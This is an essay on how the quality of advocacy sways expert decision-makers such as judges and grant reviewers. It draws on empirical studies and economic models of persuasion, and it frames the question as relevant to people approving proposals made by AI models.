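# How advocacy quality sways expert decision-makers, and what that implies for human approval of AI proposals

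## What it means for advocacy to sway a decision

Courts, research funders and regulators rely on people who hear arguments and then decide. They are required to decide on the substance, but the outcome can also depend on how well a case is argued. Legal scholars, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to measure the size of this effect.

Suppose a capable lawyer argues a case and wins. The same judge then hears the case again, with no memory of the first hearing, and a poor lawyer loses it. In *Human Capital in Court*, a study of lawyers at the US Supreme Court, Nelson and Epstein (2022) describe a similar experiment they would run if they could, in which an experienced lawyer presents the case and history is then rerun with a novice. One changed verdict would prove little, since a judge might decide the same case differently on another day. But over many reruns, the gap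 in win rates could only come from the lawyers. The gap would not show which verdicts were right, because the poor lawyer may have missed a decisive precedent, or the good one may have persuaded the judge to overlook a real weakness in the case.

The *adjudicator* is the person, panel or AI model that decides. An *advocate* is whoever presents the case for one outcome, such as a lawyer, grant applicant, lobbyist or AI model. The *merits* are the facts, law or real quality that should settle the decision, however well anyone presents them. The *advocacy effect*, which the rerun would measure, is the change in the chance of a favourable decision when only the quality of the advocacy changes and the merits stay fixed.

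A large language model is a computer program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write answers, arguments and code, and can also carry out tasks by itself. Such models make mistakes and sometimes take actions nobody wanted, so organisations often require a person's approval, or *sign-off*, before a model's proposal takes effect. The person signing off is an adjudicator, and the model arguing for its proposal is an advocate.

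A *hard case* is one on which competent experts, given the same material, disagree. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, identified hard cases as appeals in which at least one judge dissented. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, instead used a program that estimated the chances of a win, a loss and a settlement at each filing in 102,721 US civil cases. They counted a case as hard when no outcome was clearly the most likely. Overall, 61% of the forecasts were correct, but 95% to 97% were correct when the program gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance. A forecast can also be uncertain because the file contains little information, so an uncertain forecast doesn't necessarily mean that experts would disagree. Scholars dispute how common hard cases are. Judges tend to report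 that only a small minority of their cases are hard, while economic theories of settlement predict the opposite, because the parties should settle the easy ones.

### Why win rates mislead

Counting wins is not a sound way to measure advocates' ability, because wins also depend on which cases they take. Lawyers with a strong reputation can turn weak cases away, and clients with money and a good case can hire them, so a high win rate may reflect good cases and ordinary lawyering. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, a study of public defenders in Las Vegas, write that where lawyers and clients choose each other, it is difficult and perhaps impossible to tell ability from case selection. Selection can also make a lawyer's record look worse than it should, if people in desperate trouble seek out the best lawyer.

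Even if lawyers and clients did not choose each other, a lawyer's win rate would depend on which side the lawyer usually takes. *Data-Driven Law Firm Rankings to Reduce Information Asymmetry in Legal Disputes* (Mojon, Mahari and Lera, 2024) covers 60,540 civil suits from US federal courts. Defendants won 86% of the civil rights cases and 70% of the contract cases. Judged by win rate, a firm of average skill that defends civil rights suits will look far better than an equally skilled firm that brings them.

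Most disputes settle and never reach a judge. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews four decades of research and concludes that litigated disputes are not a random sample of all disputes. In the model that began the debate, published by George Priest and Benjamin Klein in 1984, close cases are the most likely to go to trial because the two sides' forecasts differ most in those cases. If advocacy also matters most in close cases, its effect measured at trial will overstate its effect across all disputes.

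Researchers who have only court records can try to compare similar lawyers facing similar opponents. Nelson and Epstein took 1,080 Supreme Court cases in which the federal government's own specialist advocates appeared on one side, so every lawyer on the other side faced a similar opponent. They then matched lawyers who had argued there before with first-time advocates who had similar law schools, types of firm and past clerkships and who represented the same kind of side. Before these steps, experience was associated with an advantage of about 10 percentage points. After them, the advantage was 11 points on a single justice's vote and nearly 14 on winning the case. This gives some reassurance that the differences they corrected for do not explain the gap. But matching balances only what the researchers recorded, and Nelson and Epstein found no usable measure of how strong each case was.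 They argue instead that the Court hears so few cases that ambitious lawyers compete even for those they are likely to lose.

### Three ways to hold the merits fixed

Stronger evidence comes from settings where chance, or an experimenter, determines who argues what.

Some courts assign defence lawyers to poor defendants more or less at random. Each lawyer then gets, on average, the same mix of strong and weak cases, so lasting differences in results must come from the lawyers. Abrams and Yoon studied felony cases assigned this way, and Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied murder cases in Philadelphia. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?*, compared co-defendants in the same San Francisco case who had different types of lawyer, which comes even closer to one case argued twice.

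Studies that randomly assign lawyers to cases measure the effect of everything a lawyer does, and much of that happens away from the judge. A lawyer can find a witness or negotiate a good deal with the prosecutor. Abrams and Yoon found signs that the differences in sentences in their data came partly from plea bargaining, where the lawyer has to persuade the prosecutor. So a large effect of lawyers on outcomes doesn't necessarily mean that judges are easy to sway.

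**Swapping advocates between sides.** An experimenter can also have every advocate argue both sides of the same case, as Suttle and Lillis did with AI models. They took 15 appeals that had divided the original judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had four language models write arguments for both sides of each. They then gave 20 AI judges the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. Since chance determined which advocate got which side, each would win about half its contests if the arguments made no difference. They define *persuadability* as how far the actual results depart from an even split.

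Swapping removes the effect of the merits, but as Suttle and Lillis point out, it cannot distinguish a firm judge from one who decides by tossing a coin, because neither favours one advocate over another. GPT-5-nano, a small model run on its lowest reasoning setting, scored as the least persuadable judge. But its score did not reflect firmness, since it changed its verdict 58% of the time when the experimenters reversed the order of the two sides in trials between the strongest and weakest advocates. The results also depend on the pool of advocates, because four equally good ones would make any judge look immovable.

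**Changing or withholding the text.** A third approach keeps the case the same but changes what the adjudicator reads about it. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had professional editors spend about six hours on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students. Thirty economists, who didn't know that any papers had been edited, then each judged five original papers and edited versions of five others. On average, they put their chance of accepting a paper for a conference at 58.8% for the originals and 8.4 percentage points higher for the edited versions.

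Attributing this effect to writing assumes that the editors improved the prose and left the technical content alone. Both assumptions look safe. Separate writing experts rated the edited versions clearly better, and the editors, who were not economists, had neither the instructions nor the expertise to change the economics. A bigger reservation is that the economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, and people who read that fast may rely on the prose more than a careful referee would. Feld and colleagues also argue that good writing is part of what makes a paper good, in which case some of the 8.4 points was deserved.

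Keeping the substance fixed is harder when a rewrite changes more than clarity. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI models as peer reviewers, used rewrites that made a paper's claims sound more or less confident while the evidence and scope were meant to stay the same. The researchers checked this by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of passages from the original and the rewrite. This check will catch a missing result, but it may well miss the removal of a "may", which can turn a cautious claim into a false one.

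A cruder test is to withhold the proposal text. Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*, report an experiment by the Dutch Research Council in a competition for awards of €800,000. The council recruited a second set of reviewers and gave half of them the full proposals with the applicants' CVs. The other half got the CVs and a one-paragraph summary of each project. Reviewers with the full text ranked pairs of applications in the same order as the regular panel 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for reviewers without it. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

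The proposals may still have mattered, by swaying individual reviewers in different directions. When Simsek and colleagues looked only at the scores for the proposed research, two reviewers who had both read the full texts agreed on just 53.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, so removing the text could not have lowered agreement much. Withholding a proposal also removes the research plan along with its presentation, so even a large difference would not have isolated the effect of advocacy.

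### A simple model

The pieces fit together in a small model, which is only illustrative:

> log-odds of approval = prior leaning + (weight × merits) + (weight × advocacy gap)

The prior leaning is how the adjudicator inclines before hearing about the particular case. The advocacy gap is how much better the case for approval is argued than the case against, and each of the two weights measures how strongly the adjudicator responds. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and chances below 50% have negative log-odds. The scale is useful because influences can be added together on it without ever pushing a chance below zero or above 100%.

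Suppose a better advocate adds 0.5 to the log-odds and nothing else changes:

| Chance before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 62% | 12 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −0.89 | 29% | 9 |
| 2% | −3.89 | −3.39 | 3% | 1 |

The same advocacy skill changes the chance of winning most in close cases and very little in hopeless ones. This does not depend on the choice of logarithms. Klerman and Lee give an example that uses bell curves from the Priest and Klein model. A fixed shift in how a party sees the facts cuts the estimated chance of winning from 50% to 16% when the case sits on the dividing line, but only from 2.2% to 0.1% when the case starts far on the losing side.

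Small gains can still matter across many proposals. If 1,000 proposals each had a 2% chance of approval, the push of 0.5 would raise the expected number of approvals from 20 to about 33.

The rise that Feld and colleagues found, from 58.8% to 67.2%, corresponds to a push of about 0.36. This conversion is rough because it treats an average over many papers as if it were one paper.

Mojon and colleagues fitted a closely related model to their lawsuits. In it, the defendant's chance of winning depends on a built-in advantage for that type of case plus the gap between the two law firms' scores. On a test set with equal numbers of wins for each side, the scores predicted the winner nearly 60% of the time. But the model has no term for the merits, so a firm that usually has strong cases gets a higher score. Tort cases (claims for injury or other harm) show how much this could matter. Defendants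 won 85% of them, yet the fitted built-in advantage was only 0.32, which gives the defendant a 58% chance of winning when the two firms' scores are equal. Presumably most of the difference went into the scores of firms that defend tort suits. The fit doesn't show whether those firms argue well or just have good cases.

The illustrative model's weakest assumption is that the advocate's push is the same size in easy and hard cases. An adjudicator might ignore the advocate entirely when the answer is plain. Lera and colleagues report that richer information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for predictable cases but added little for unpredictable ones. That seems odd if lawyers matter most when a case is close, but it is probably weak evidence against the model. A firm's past record is a crude guide to how well it argues one case, and a case counts as unpredictable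 partly because such information failed to predict its outcome.

### Being open to argument and being swayed by it

An advocacy effect is not in itself a fault. Legal systems require adjudicators to hear both sides, which would be pointless if nothing they heard could change the result. A judge who has already decided cannot give a fair hearing. Suttle and Lillis contrast this with the opposite failing, in which a judge always agrees with the most convincing advocate or with whoever spoke last.

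An advocate can do better than a rival by raising a point that the adjudicator would have missed, or by putting the same point more convincingly. A new point gives the adjudicator more to base a decision on. Better presentation may make a sound argument easier to follow, but it can help an unsound one just as much. To separate the effects of content and style, Suttle and Lillis had AI advocates argue against copies of themselves, after giving one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins. Content therefore made some difference, but the experiment doesn't show how much style mattered.

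The influence of advocacy on a decision should be judged by how much of it reflects the merits of the case, which researchers can test by assigning a skilled advocate to the wrong side. An adjudicator who responds to skill will make better decisions if skill mainly helps those who are right, but is rewarding performance if it helps the wrong side just as much. Researchers can run this test only where they know the right answer, for example by planting a flaw in a proposal and seeing who approves it. They can't run it on hard cases, which have no agreed answer and leave the most room for advocacy to influence the decision.

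## How an argument changes an expert's decision

An advocate can change an adjudicator's decision by providing new information, making the case easier to follow, tying known facts together in a story, or appearing to know the subject. One good brief may do all four, but they differ in how much they favour the side that is right.

### New information

A lawyer may find a witness, or an applicant may report a test result, that the adjudicator didn't know about. The adjudicator then asks how much more likely this evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and revises their estimate of how likely the claim is. Economists call someone who does this without error a rational Bayesian, after the law of probability called Bayes's rule. Extra information can't make such a person's decisions worse on average, but it may not improve them, even if every reported fact is true, because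 the advocate chooses where to look.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge minds wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt and decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but must report the results in full.

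With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, since 30% is below 50%. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also, with probability 3/7, an innocent one. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 of the guilty and 70 × 3/7 = 30 of the innocent. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and on seeing an incriminating result calculates:

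> chance of guilt = 30 / (30 + 30) = 50%

A 50% chance of guilt is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 defendants out of 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor can't get any more convictions than this. If the investigation incriminated one more innocent person, the chance of guilt after an incriminating result would drop to 30/61, and the judge would acquit everybody.

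| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's design | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The judge gets 70 of 100 verdicts right with the prosecutor's evidence, the same number as without it. The evidence only replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

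The highest conviction rate the prosecutor can reach is the share of guilty defendants divided by the judge's threshold. A stricter standard of proof therefore greatly limits the prosecutor's influence. At a threshold of 90%, the judge would convict about 33 defendants, of whom about 3 would be innocent. At a threshold of 50%, the highest possible conviction rate is twice the share of guilty defendants, so it is 4% if 2% are guilty and 90% if 45% are. As in the log-odds model, advocacy can have the most effect in close cases.

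Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor could not do better against this judge under any other rules of communication, including rules that allow lying or withholding. So 60% is the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve, and better wording could raise it only if the judge made mistakes.

The result assumes that the prosecutor controls all the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of full reporting by noting that US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, but they concede that an unexpected witness would disrupt the prosecutor's plan. A good defence lawyer could also disrupt it by ordering a second forensic test. A poor one would not order the test, so the prosecutor gets closest to a 60% conviction rate when the defence lawyer is much weaker than the prosecutor.

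The prosecutor also has to know how many defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the design above, half of the convicted were guilty and none of the acquitted were, so 20% of defendants were guilty. If earlier investigations were all complete, 40% were guilty. A researcher who has only the conviction rate likewise can't tell how much of it is due to advocacy.

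### Clearer presentation

In *Adversarial Decision-Making* (2016), Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz quote advice to law students to sort, organise and simplify the evidence before presenting it to a jury. This preparation saves the adjudicator effort without adding any facts, so someone with an hour for a long file will read more of it and misread less.

The benefit can be expressed with their model of a court that makes errors. The court asks how likely the evidence would be under each side's explanation and tries to pick the better one:

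> log-odds that the plaintiff wins = λ × (log-likelihood under the plaintiff's explanation − log-likelihood under the defendant's)

Here λ (lambda) measures how accurately the court compares the two explanations. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely under the plaintiff's explanation. With λ at 0, each side wins half the time. With λ at 1, the plaintiff wins two times in three, and with λ at 3, eight times in nine. Froeb and colleagues treat λ as a property of the court, but clear argument from both sides should plausibly raise it, so that the better explanation wins more often.

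Clearer presentation reliably improves decisions when both sides provide it, but when only one side does, whether it helps depends on whether that side is right. A judge who follows one brief easily and half understands the other is not comparing them more accurately, and may prefer the one that is easier to read. An advocate who simplifies a case also chooses what to leave out of it.

Froeb and colleagues mention a guess by the statistician Irving J. Good that the smallest change people can perceive in their own degree of belief is roughly a move from even odds to 5 to 4, or from 50% to 56%. If Good was right, the difference in merits in a very close case may be too small for the adjudicator to notice, and a difference in presentation could easily be larger.

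### A story that fits the facts

Lawyers on both sides of a trial often work with the same evidence and disagree about what it means. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study advocates who add no facts, only an interpretation. Their adjudicator adopts whichever of the offered interpretations makes the known facts most likely.

In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor starts out thinking that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. In that case the forecast for the next company is:

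> (successes + 1) / (companies + 2)

In the example, the same success rate applies to all five companies, so the forecast should be 4/7, or 57%. An advocate argues that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Counting only those three raises the forecast to 4/5, or 80%.

The false story also fits the record better than the true one. Two failures followed by three successes had a 1.7% chance under a single success rate, and an 8.3% chance if a new rate applied from the third company on. An investor who picks the story that fits best will pick the false one, even when the true one is also presented. The advocate has an advantage because they see the results before deciding where to put the break.

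Fit also limits what an advocate can claim. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an investor who thinks 20% of investment funds are good and will buy one only if the chance that it is good reaches 50%. A particular fund had high returns last year. The investor believes that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time, which puts this fund's chance of being good at 43%. If the broker claims that high returns prove a fund is good, the investor rejects the claim because it makes last year's result more surprising: at most 20% of funds would have high returns, compared with 35% on the investor's own view. The broker can instead say that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them a little under 19% of the time. This fits the result as well as the investor's own view does and raises the chance to 57%, so the investor buys.

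Stories can improve decisions too. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split a story's effect on the adjudicator into two parts. The first is the value of replacing the adjudicator's own reading of the evidence with the correct one. The second is the effect of replacing the correct reading with the advocate's, which can't be positive on average because no other reading leads to better decisions in the long run. An advocate's story therefore helps most when the adjudicator couldn't interpret the evidence alone, as when a patient needs a doctor to explain a test result. It does harm when the adjudicator would have read the evidence correctly without help.

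The theory assumes that the listener can't invent explanations, doesn't discount those from biased sources and doesn't allow for the advocate's freedom to tailor a story to the facts. These are strong assumptions, though Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results survive when they make the listener more sceptical. But the first still looks wrong for an experienced judge in a familiar area of law, who will think of rival explanations unprompted. It is easier to accept when a case depends on expertise the judge lacks. Froeb and colleagues give the example of competition tribunals, whose lay members must choose between two economists' models of how a merger will affect prices, though they could not have built either.

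### Credibility

An adjudicator can also treat the quality of an argument as evidence about the person who made it. A grant reviewer who can't check every technical step may reason that an applicant who writes carefully will probably do careful research. This inference makes some sense because the applicant will carry out the project. It makes much less sense to judge a client's innocence by the lawyer's fluency, because the two are almost unrelated except to the extent that good lawyers turn away weak cases.

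Economists call this *costly signalling*. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. As Kamenica and Gentzkow summarise it, the signal is easier to send the more able the sender is. Employers can therefore learn something about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

Good writing can work the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a grant is worth 10 units of effort to any applicant, and that polishing a proposal takes a strong researcher 4 units and a weak one 12. Only strong researchers will polish their proposals, so a reviewer can identify them without following the science. This works only because the grant is worth more than the strong researcher's effort and less than the weak one's. If a writing tool cuts the effort to 1 unit for everyone, everyone will polish, and a reviewer who still rewards polish will be choosing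 at random.

Real signals are rarely so clean, and they can lose their value gradually. Say half of all applicants are strong and 90% of those write well:

| Share of weak applicants who write well | Chance that a well-written proposal comes from a strong applicant |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

Strong applicants write equally well in the first and last rows, but weak applicants find good writing easier to produce in the last row, as one would expect when a language model will write fluently for anyone. This route improves decisions as long as good writing is harder for weak applicants than for strong ones. After that, it still changes decisions but doesn't improve them.

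Even a signal that works can be wasteful. The economist Paul Milgrom's article *Good News and Bad News* mentions, alongside Spence's model, a similar analysis of the "rat race", in which employees work faster than is good for society to stand out from less talented colleagues. Researchers who spend weeks polishing proposals may be doing something similar.

### When a rival advocate protects the decision

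Courts count on the opposing side to expose missing evidence and bad explanations. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; journal version 1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined when this works, assuming that advocates can hide facts but can't fake them.

A sufficiently sceptical listener may not need a rival advocate to bring out the facts. For example, suppose a company has a safety score from 1 to 10 for its product and may keep it secret. If the regulator assumes that any secret score is a 1, every company with a higher score will publish it. But the regulator has to know that the score exists and which way the company wants the decision to go. If some honest companies never ran the test, the regulator can infer much less from silence.

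As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes the theory, an unsophisticated listener learns only what somebody discloses. A rival advocate helps because when one side wants to hide a fact, the other often wants to disclose it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not enough in general to protect such a listener, but it helps more when the two sides' interests are sufficiently opposed.

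Eloquence has no effect in this theory, which assumes that everyone understands a fact once it is disclosed. Unequal skill between advocates is still a problem, because the weaker one may not have found the damaging document or may not see why it matters. The decision-maker's scepticism is then a better safeguard than rivalry between advocates. A regulator who knows which tests a company should have run can ask for the results, however good the company's lawyers are.

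Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will make the effort to find them. Beniers and colleagues explain the reasoning. A decision-maker can adopt one policy, adopt an opposing one or keep the status quo, and can reward investigators only according to the decision. A single investigator asked to find arguments on both sides has no reason to keep looking after finding a good one for one policy, because an equally good argument against it would cancel the first and preserve the status quo, which is also the result of finding nothing. If the decision-maker pays for keeping the status quo, the investigator can collect by doing nothing. Two advocates, each paid when their own side wins, both have a reason to search. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, likewise finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial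 experts, and extends the theory to contracts that also pay for the information itself.

The model assumes that the two advocates are equally good at searching, and the results change if they aren't. Suppose there is a strong argument on each side and the right decision is to change nothing. If each advocate has a 60% chance of finding their own side's argument, the decision-maker hears only one argument, and so decides wrongly, 48% of the time. These errors favour each side equally often. If one advocate instead has a 90% chance and the other 30%, the average is the same, but the decision-maker errs in favour of the better advocate 63% of the time and in favour of the weaker one 3% of the time, for a total of 66%. A decision-maker who knew how poor the weaker advocate's search was could allow for it, but rivalry between advocates was supposed to make that sophistication unnecessary.

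Timing can also weaken the incentive to look for evidence. Beniers and colleagues show that once one side has found its evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, so it will stop looking unless it is rewarded for that result. They suggest having the two sides search in turn, so that the second side's reward can depend on what the first has found. A finance ministry, for example, looks for cuts after the spending ministries have made their requests.

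When the facts are already known, as in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, rivalry between advocates can leave the investor with the forecast they started with. Suppose one advocate wants the investor to back the entrepreneur, another wants the opposite, and the investor will consider any explanation. The first advocate's story raises the forecast to 80%. The second can reply that those two failures and three successes were bound to happen, however able the entrepreneur was. No story fits the facts better than one that makes them certain. But facts that were certain either way are not evidence about ability, so the investor returns to the starting forecast of 50%. The first advocate can use the same reply against any story that lowers the forecast below 50%.

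Evenly matched advocates therefore cancel out the evidence, including the informative part. In this example, the correct forecast was 57%. A jury in the same position would reach the same verdict as it would have without the disputed evidence. Facts that allow only one reading, such as blood on the defendant's hands, would still count.

The cancelling depends on both advocates being able to find the best-fitting story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge this by limiting their conclusion about juries to skilled attorneys. If one side can't produce a good reply, the investor is in the same position as with a single persuader and again forecasts 80%. On this theory, the evidence counts for too little when the advocates are evenly matched, and the better advocate decides what it means when they aren't.

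Honest advocates are at a disadvantage because the true explanation attributes some events to luck, and a false explanation can fit those events better. If the investor is open to any explanation, an optimistic advocate can push the forecast as high as 99% against a rival who wants it to be 57% and argues by telling the truth. If the rival instead argues for 57% with whichever story best fits the record, the advocate can push the forecast only to 76%. The rival's story then fits the record 29 times better than the truth does.

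Froeb and colleagues start from a similar point but reach a more hopeful result. In their model, a court that can compare explanations without error ends up with the best one, because any advocate who exaggerates can lose to a rival who stays closer to the evidence. If the court makes errors, both sides exaggerate, and its decisions lean on average towards the side with the less likely and more extreme explanation. This bias shrinks as the court becomes more accurate or as evidence accumulates.

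The two theories reach different conclusions mainly because they allow advocates different explanations. Froeb and colleagues' advocates must choose from a fixed family of statistical models, and the best-fitting one is by definition the right answer. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's advocates can say that whatever happened was inevitable. An adjudicator can bring a real dispute closer to Froeb and colleagues' setting by restricting the explanations each side can offer, for instance by making each side commit to a method of analysis before seeing the data. Such a rule should matter most when one side argues much better than the other, since both theories assume that each advocate finds the best available case, which a weak advocate won't do.

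## Appellate judges and the quality of briefs and oral argument

An appeal court reviews another court's decision. It hears no witnesses and rarely reopens the facts, so an advocate can do little except argue. At the US Supreme Court, each side files a written argument, or brief, and its lawyer then answers the nine justices' questions for about half an hour. If better lawyers win more votes there, the reason is probably something the justices read or heard, rather than a plea bargain or a new witness. But clients choose these lawyers and the lawyers choose their cases, so researchers still have to separate the lawyer's effect from the merits of the case.

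### A justice's private grades

Harry Blackmun, a Supreme Court justice from 1970 to 1994, privately graded the lawyers who argued before him. Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006), in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, used these grades to measure the quality of oral argument in a random sample of 539 cases. Because Blackmun changed his system twice, from letters to marks out of 100 and then to a scale of 1 to 8, the researchers converted each grade into the number of standard deviations (typical distances from the average) it fell above or below his average on that scale. They then tested whether the gap between the two lawyers' grades in each case predicted the justices' votes.

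The study left out Blackmun's own votes because he may have given higher grades to lawyers whose side he already favoured. His grades would then predict his votes even if no argument had ever changed his mind.

The other justices' votes followed the grades closely. The appellant is the side that asks the Court to reverse the lower court's decision:

| Quality of oral argument | Predicted chance of a vote to reverse | Change in log-odds |
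| --- | --- | --- |
| Appellant's lawyer clearly worse | 38.6% | −0.84 |
| Everything at its average | 59.2% | 0 |
| Appellant's lawyer clearly better | 77.9% | +0.89 |

On the log-odds scale, a clearly better lawyer helps about as much as a clearly worse one hurts.

Johnson and colleagues did not find that justices rely more on a good lawyer when a case is complex. Advocacy could still matter most in close cases, because a case's complexity doesn't determine how close it is.

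### Did Blackmun grade the lawyer or the case?

The political scientist Jeffrey Lax objected in 2012 that it is easier to argue well with the law on your side. If some cases are easier to decide one way, a good grade may only reflect the lawyer's better case, and the arguments may have changed nothing. Johnson and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that the Court takes difficult cases, in which neither side clearly has the better position. Lax accepts that most of the cases are difficult but points out that they can still lean one way.

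A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that lawyers have no effect on votes. In half of appeals the case for reversal is strong and appellants get 80% of the votes, and in the other half it is weak and they get 40%. Suppose also that Blackmun gives the appellant's lawyer the higher grade in 90% of the strong appeals and 10% of the weak ones. Appellants whose lawyers got the higher grade would then receive 76% of the votes, and those whose lawyers got the lower grade 44%, which is close to the real figures. If the grades matched the strength of the case only 70% of the time, the split would be 68% to 52%. So the merits could explain nearly everything Johnson and colleagues found, but only if the grades followed the merits very closely.

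The votes might also have influenced the grades. *Does Quality Matter?* (Corley and Feldman 2023) reviews research finding that justices ask more questions of the side they will vote against, and in harsher language. A lawyer who faces half an hour of hostile questions will probably look worse than one who gets friendly ones. Leaving out Blackmun's votes doesn't solve this problem, because the hostile questions can come from the other eight justices.

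To check what Blackmun was paying attention to, Johnson and colleagues sampled sentences from his notes on the arguments and found that 95% concerned substance. This is good evidence that he was not just grading lawyers on their delivery. But it also makes Lax's objection harder to dismiss, because the case affects what a lawyer can say far more than how well they say it.

Some evidence suggests that the grades measured the lawyers. Blackmun gave higher grades to lawyers from the Solicitor General's office, which represents the federal government at the Supreme Court, and to former Supreme Court clerks and graduates of elite law schools. If he had graded only the cases, these lawyers would have scored higher only if their cases were stronger. Lax thinks they might have been, since winnable cases attract good lawyers.

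Lax also describes an error in the opposite direction. The grades record Blackmun's impressions of the arguments, and if they exaggerated the real differences between lawyers, the study would understate how much a given difference matters. Oral argument seems likely to have moved some votes, but the estimated effect of 0.89 is probably due in part to the case itself.

### Briefs

Justices generally say that briefs matter more than oral argument. Corley and Feldman quote Ruth Bader Ginsburg and John Roberts saying so, and Roberts adds that bad writing makes him doubt the substance. Johnson and colleagues had no measure of the briefs, so their oral argument grades might have been a proxy for brief quality.

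Corley and Feldman found the briefs for 489 of the 539 cases. They scored each brief out of 100 with BriefCatch, a commercial editing program for lawyers that assesses features such as sentence length, transitions, wordiness and legal jargon. They also counted the Supreme Court precedents each brief cited, as a rough measure of its legal substance.

The side with the better-written brief had no advantage, and did slightly worse, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Scores from Grammarly, a general writing program, gave much the same result. Citing more precedents than the other side was associated with winning. The predicted chance of a justice voting for the appellant was 68.7% when the citation gap was one standard deviation (about 20 cases) above average in the appellant's favour, and 54.8% when it was one standard deviation below. This evidence is thin, because the result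 only just passed a one-sided statistical test.

Corley and Feldman conclude that justices respond to substance more than style. That may be right, but their comparison measures the quality of briefs less well than the quality of oral argument. The briefs were scored by a program that counts long sentences, which is no test of whether an argument is good, while the oral arguments were graded by Blackmun, who heard them and understood the cases. Justices also read the briefs before they hear the lawyers. If a good brief made Blackmun more receptive to that side's lawyer, some of the brief's influence would show up in the oral grade. An earlier study by Feldman, which did not account for oral argument, found that justices tended to vote for the side with the better-written brief.

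Blackmun's grades still predicted votes after Corley and Feldman controlled for the briefs, the justices' ideology and the lawyers' credentials. The predicted chance of a vote for the appellant was 48.4% when the grade gap was one standard deviation below its average and 74.0% when it was one standard deviation above. Each standard deviation corresponds to a change of about 0.55 in the log-odds of a vote for the appellant.

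Their model also estimates how far each case leaned towards one side for reasons they had not measured, a result that deserves more attention than they give it. The standard deviation of these leanings is about 2.7 on the log-odds scale, five times the effect of a better oral argument. If a case leaned towards the appellant by this much, each justice would have a predicted chance of about 96% of voting for the appellant, and the lawyers could hardly change that. Some of the leaning may come from arguments that impressed every justice except Blackmun, but much of it presumably comes from the merits. This supports Lax's view that many Supreme Court cases are not evenly balanced.

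The range from 48.4% to 74.0% applies to a case with no unmeasured leaning. Across cases that lean as much as these did, the same difference in oral argument would raise the average chance of a vote from about 49% to 63%, or 14 points instead of 26.

Other political scientists used a statistical model of thousands of Supreme Court briefs to estimate how a side's chance of winning would change if every factor its lawyers can control moved from the worst value in the data to the best. In the least favourable conditions, such as a hostile Court, the chance rose from 1% to 89%. In the most favourable conditions, it rose from 53% to 99.9%. When the factors moved only from the 5th percentile to the 95th, the gains were 68 and 40 percentage points.

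None of the four gains was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the data are compatible with much smaller effects. The factors include emotional language and clarity, but also the numbers of briefs, lawyers and outside groups that signed on. A strong or important case may attract more briefs, lawyers and signatories, so the estimates don't show what would happen if the same two sides wrote better briefs.

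An advocate can also influence an appeal court's written opinion, which guides later cases, without changing who wins. Corley and Feldman cite a count of 22 Supreme Court cases between 1955 and 1993 in which the majority opinion shared at least 30% of its language with one side's brief. The shared passages often described the facts or characterised the law. Studies that measure only votes will miss this influence.

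### Experienced advocates

Researchers can also compare lawyers who have argued in a court before with those who haven't. This avoids relying on one justice's grades of the arguments, but experience is a cruder measure of quality, since some newcomers argue better than some veterans.

Nelson and Epstein estimate that experienced lawyers opposing the federal government at the Supreme Court are 11 percentage points more likely than inexperienced ones to win a justice's vote and nearly 14 points more likely to win the case. At the success rates in their data, these differences correspond to very roughly 0.46 and 0.60 in log-odds. The data cover 9,671 votes in cases from 1980 to 2017. The government won 65% of the cases, and a third of its opponents had argued at the Court before.

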